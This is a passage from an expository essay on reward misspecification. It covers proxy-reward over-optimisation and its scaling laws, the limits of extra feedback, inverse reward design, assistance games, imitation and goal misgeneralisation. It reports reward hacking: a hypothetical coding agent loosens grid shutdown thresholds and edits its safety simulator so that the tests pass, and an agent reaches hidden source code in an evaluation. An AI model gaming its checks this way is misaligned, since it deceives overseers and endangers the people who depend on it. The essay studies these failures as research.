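Every such model is likely to be somewhat wrong (as covered in the discussion of misspecified behavioural models). Skalse and Abate note that a complete one would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. They also note that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried to learn the model of behaviour from data in a separate step from the reward. A learner can therefore detect a wrong reward only by making assumptions about people, whereas it can test its estimate of p much more directly by crossing the bridge.

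### Over-optimising a proxy reward

An error in the reward may do little harm until something optimises the reward hard. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to a prompt. A model writes two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The rare answer is poor but triggers a flaw in the reward model, which gives it the highest score. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks reliable in ordinary use. But if we sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, the poor answer is selected whenever it appears. The chance of this is 2% with one sample, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred.

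Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score closely followed

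d(a − bd) for picking the best of n answers

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

The formulas imply different rates of decline. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and disappears at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. That divergence is about log n − 1, so if quality peaks when choosing the best of 54 answers, the whole gain would disappear when choosing the best of about 440,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears when d is about 2.7 (e) times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the fitted curve holds that far, training for 2.7 times as long as the best stopping point would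 undo all the improvement.

Methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Discouraging long answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

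Sometimes performance hardly improves before it declines. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points during training. After training, it got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier errors. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The two measures diverged across three early checkpoints, which were tested on 84 examples.

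| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

The drop between steps 15 and 30 is five examples and could be chance, but the full-size test at the end leaves little doubt about the direction.

A wrong reward doesn't always make quality decline. In the simplest counterexample, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the reward is too high by the same amount for every answer, so it still ranks them all correctly. Gao and colleagues show that normally distributed errors unrelated to quality only slow the improvement. Quality falls only if the errors favour particular bad answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports such a case from an automated search for better prompts. One change raised a score for agreement with reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying their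 vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

The premise also depends on what "stronger" means. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This counts against the premise if strength means size, although they tried only two sizes. Both models could only write text. With tools, a more capable agent can reach outcomes that a weaker one can't, such as access to the hidden source code in METR's evaluation.

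### How much feedback helps

If errors in the reward come from too little feedback, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the benefit grows very slowly. In their model, the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

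σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner can't do better than the best relevant one. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. With p = 1, the most favourable case, 1,000 comparisons permit a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million permit 5.4. A thousand times as much feedback therefore raises the maximum gain by less than 40%. The formula also suggests that K, the limit on optimisation, should grow in line with log(pM). Setting K lower wastes feedback, while setting it higher risks over-optimisation.

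Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in quality closely followed √(log M), with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted far worse, but one proportional to log M often fitted almost as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. As in the earlier experiment, the judge was a model, and real people may be less consistent.

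Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The survey also warns against relying on a reward model's test accuracy. Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring did better than others on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

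Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a sufficiently capable agent no practical amount of feedback would be enough. Their designer conveys some information about the true reward, and an agent that knows the environment maximises the resulting proxy. Let V be the lowest acceptable true reward, and ε roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to human preferences. Let q be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The proxy must then contain at least

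(1/q) [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about the true reward. With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the part in brackets is 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits, and if q is one in a billion, 2.3 billion. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit.

The factor 1/q is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Whichever outcomes are possible, the proxy has to rank a good one highest among them. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but the list of things to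 forbid is too long to write in advance.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would probably remain enormous, but this seems to be the weakest part of the case. People's preferences have a great deal of structure. For example, someone who dislikes blackouts probably also dislikes floods. The theorem doesn't settle how much of that structure a reward model can learn, which is an empirical question.

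### Whether capability closes only one gap

In that model, a wrong reward is dangerous because the agent knows the dynamics. An agent that acts at random would struggle to get a change to the grid's software accepted, and a robot with an untrained controller falls over. Closing the gap in the dynamics therefore makes an unresolved gap in the reward more harmful. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy reward improves on having no informed agent, provided that the agent optimises it gently enough. The theorem shows that such a proxy and such a limit on optimisation exist, but does not identify them.

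The gaps also interact when the learner infers the reward from behaviour, because better knowledge of the world can make the inferred reward worse. A learner that shares the mistaken courier's belief about the bridge infers the right delay penalty. If it then learns how reliable the bridge is and assumes that the courier knows this too, it wrongly concludes, as described earlier, that the courier doesn't mind delay.

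Mistaken beliefs of this kind are common. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic study in which people's judgements about moving objects were closer to an Aristotelian theory of motion than to Newton's laws. Their method for inferring such beliefs could in principle work without known rewards, but they found that this usually made it too difficult to learn what a person actually believed.

More capability could narrow the reward gap, contrary to the argument's conclusion, because predicting people is a capability too. A learner that has read what couriers write about the bridge may work out that they underrate it, and then infer the right penalty. But this wouldn't necessarily change what the system does. An agent trained to maximise a fixed reward could understand that its designer meant something else and still maximise the reward it has. Someone has to build the system so that its knowledge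 of what people want affects its objective, and two proposals from the same research group attempt this.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer typically adjusts a reward until the agent behaves well in some training environment, so the reward is much stronger evidence about situations that came up there than about others.

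To make this precise, suppose that rewards are weighted sums of features. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote down, and φ̃ the average feature counts of an agent that follows them in the training environment. If the designer's true weights are w, that behaviour is really worth w · φ̃. A reasonably competent designer is more likely to choose a w̃ that makes this value high, with probability proportional to exp(βw · φ̃), where β now measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives

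P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(βw · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(βw · φ̃) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Each of those requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One of them treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment and runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them.

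Suppose the designer of a robot courier writes a reward of 10 for a delivery and −2 for a delay, then tests it in a town where the only routes are the bridge and the road. The robot later moves to a town that also has a short cut through a private garden, which is fast and always open. Under the reward as written, the garden is worth 10, the bridge 9 and the road 8, so a robot that takes the reward literally goes through the garden and tramples the flowers.

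With inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that no training trip involved a garden. Any weight on gardens would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about that weight and the robot keeps its prior. Suppose the prior gives a 98% chance that the designer doesn't mind and a 2% chance that crossing the garden reduces the reward by 30. The expected value of the garden is 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 9.4, which is still better than the bridge's 9. A robot that plans for the worst case values the garden at −20 and takes the bridge. If the robot can ask first, its expected reward is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 9 = 9.98, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 9.98 − 9.4 = 0.58.

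Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava, which the designer had forgotten to consider. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava. The robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

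One objection is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar is not very useful. It would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and expect the robot to resolve such cases by asking the designer, as in the garden example. That works only when the designer is available and the robot recognises that there is something to ask about.

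A more serious problem is that the method requires the true reward to be among the candidates. If the robot describes squares only by their colour values, there may be no weighted sum of those values that expresses what the designer wants, and then every reward the robot considers will be wrong. The method also assumes that designers make random errors, whereas real designers may all overlook the same thing. Even so, it seems better for a robot to treat its reward as uncertain in new places than to rely on it everywhere.

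### Assistance games

An assistance game goes further and never gives the machine a fixed reward of its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions and only the human knows the parameter θ. If the robot watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person rather than copy their desire for coffee.

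In their example, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below ⅓, one of each when it is between ⅓ and ⅔, and two paperclips otherwise. After seeing two staples, the robot knows that θ is between 0 and ⅓, with an average of ⅙. It does best by acting as if θ were ⅙. It expects 90 staples to be worth 90 × ⅚ = 75, compared with 50 for the mixture and 15 for 90 paperclips, so it makes staples.

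The game also shows why demonstrating a task well isn't always the best way to teach it. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each item is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

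Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 different rewards. The robot estimated the reward better and performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that only collected as much reward as possible.

For years, the main practical objection to assistance games was that they are too hard to solve, because the robot has to plan while keeping track of every reward the human might have. *AssistanceZero* (2025) made progress on this with an assistant that helps people build structures in Minecraft without being told what the goal is. In a human study, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed. The paper also claims that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the person's real goal and not on their feedback. However, developers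 still have to supply a set of possible goals and a model of how people respond for training, and the claim depends on how accurate these are.

The robot can also misread the human. If it expects teaching, it will read too much into ordinary actions, and if it expects ordinary actions, it may miss a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with shared rewards, a robot that takes actions literally does better with a human who teaches than a robot that expects teaching does with a human who doesn't. Taking actions literally is therefore the safer default for designers, though it isn't necessarily a correct model of the person.

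Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their best strategies assume the human and the robot have agreed in advance how to interpret each other. This isn't feasible in practice. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee caution, because a robot whose prior excludes what the person wants can become confident and stop asking. In the garden example, asking is worth 0.58 to a robot that gives the penalty a 2% chance, and nothing to one that has ruled it out.

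### Copying people without a reward

Developers can also avoid rewards and train a system to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from those that score actions directly, as imitation does, and their theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes. An imitator has no proxy reward to exploit, and if it copies accurately, it takes extreme actions about as rarely as the people it learned from.

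Moderate optimisation preserves some of this safety. Suppose an imitator would do something disastrous once in a billion attempts. Picking the best of 1,000 attempts raises the probability to at most one in a million, however bad the reward model is. Picking the best of a billion offers no such protection. The KL limit works similarly. Setting K = 0 gives pure imitation, and reliance on the reward increases as K grows.

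Besides the weaknesses described earlier, cloning requires demonstrations, which nobody can give for many of the tasks people hope advanced AI will do. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can reward an agent for curing it, but can't show it how. Cloning needs no reward function, but somebody has to decide whom to copy, which is also a judgement about what is worth achieving. For tasks that people already do well, imitation with a little optimisation still looks like the safer choice.

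### Misgeneralisation under a correct reward

Some researchers think a larger problem would remain even if developers got the reward exactly right. Shah and colleagues argued in 2022 that a correct reward isn't enough to produce a correct goal. A reward shapes a policy only through the situations that occur in training, and a policy can earn full reward in all of them while pursuing a different goal.

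Suppose a robot courier trains with the correct reward in towns where every customer has a red door. "Deliver to the customer" and "deliver to the nearest red door" then earn the same reward on every trip, so training could produce either policy. In a new town where the customer's door is green, a robot with the second policy will plan a good route to the wrong house. It knows the roads, and the reward function would correctly score the trip as a failure, but the robot no longer uses the reward function once training ends. Even if one customer in a thousand had a green door during training, the mistake would lower the average reward by only 0.01 per trip, so training would do very little to correct the policy.

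This is a strong objection to treating the reward as the whole problem. But the usual remedy, training in more varied situations, depends on having the right reward. With a correct reward, adding green doors to the training towns penalises the wrong policy, but if the robot is rewarded for reaching red doors, more variety makes it better at finding them. An incorrect reward therefore seems the more basic fault for a system that keeps learning and can recover from its errors. Misgeneralisation could easily matter more for a system that acts on its own in unfamiliar situations, where one failure may be irreversible.

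It also puts the developer in the position of the learner, who has to infer a goal from behaviour. At least two goals fit everything the robot does when it delivers parcels in training. A town with green doors would distinguish them, just as a second bridge distinguished the value of a parcel from the penalty for a delay, but the developer has to suspect that the colour of the doors matters before building such a town.
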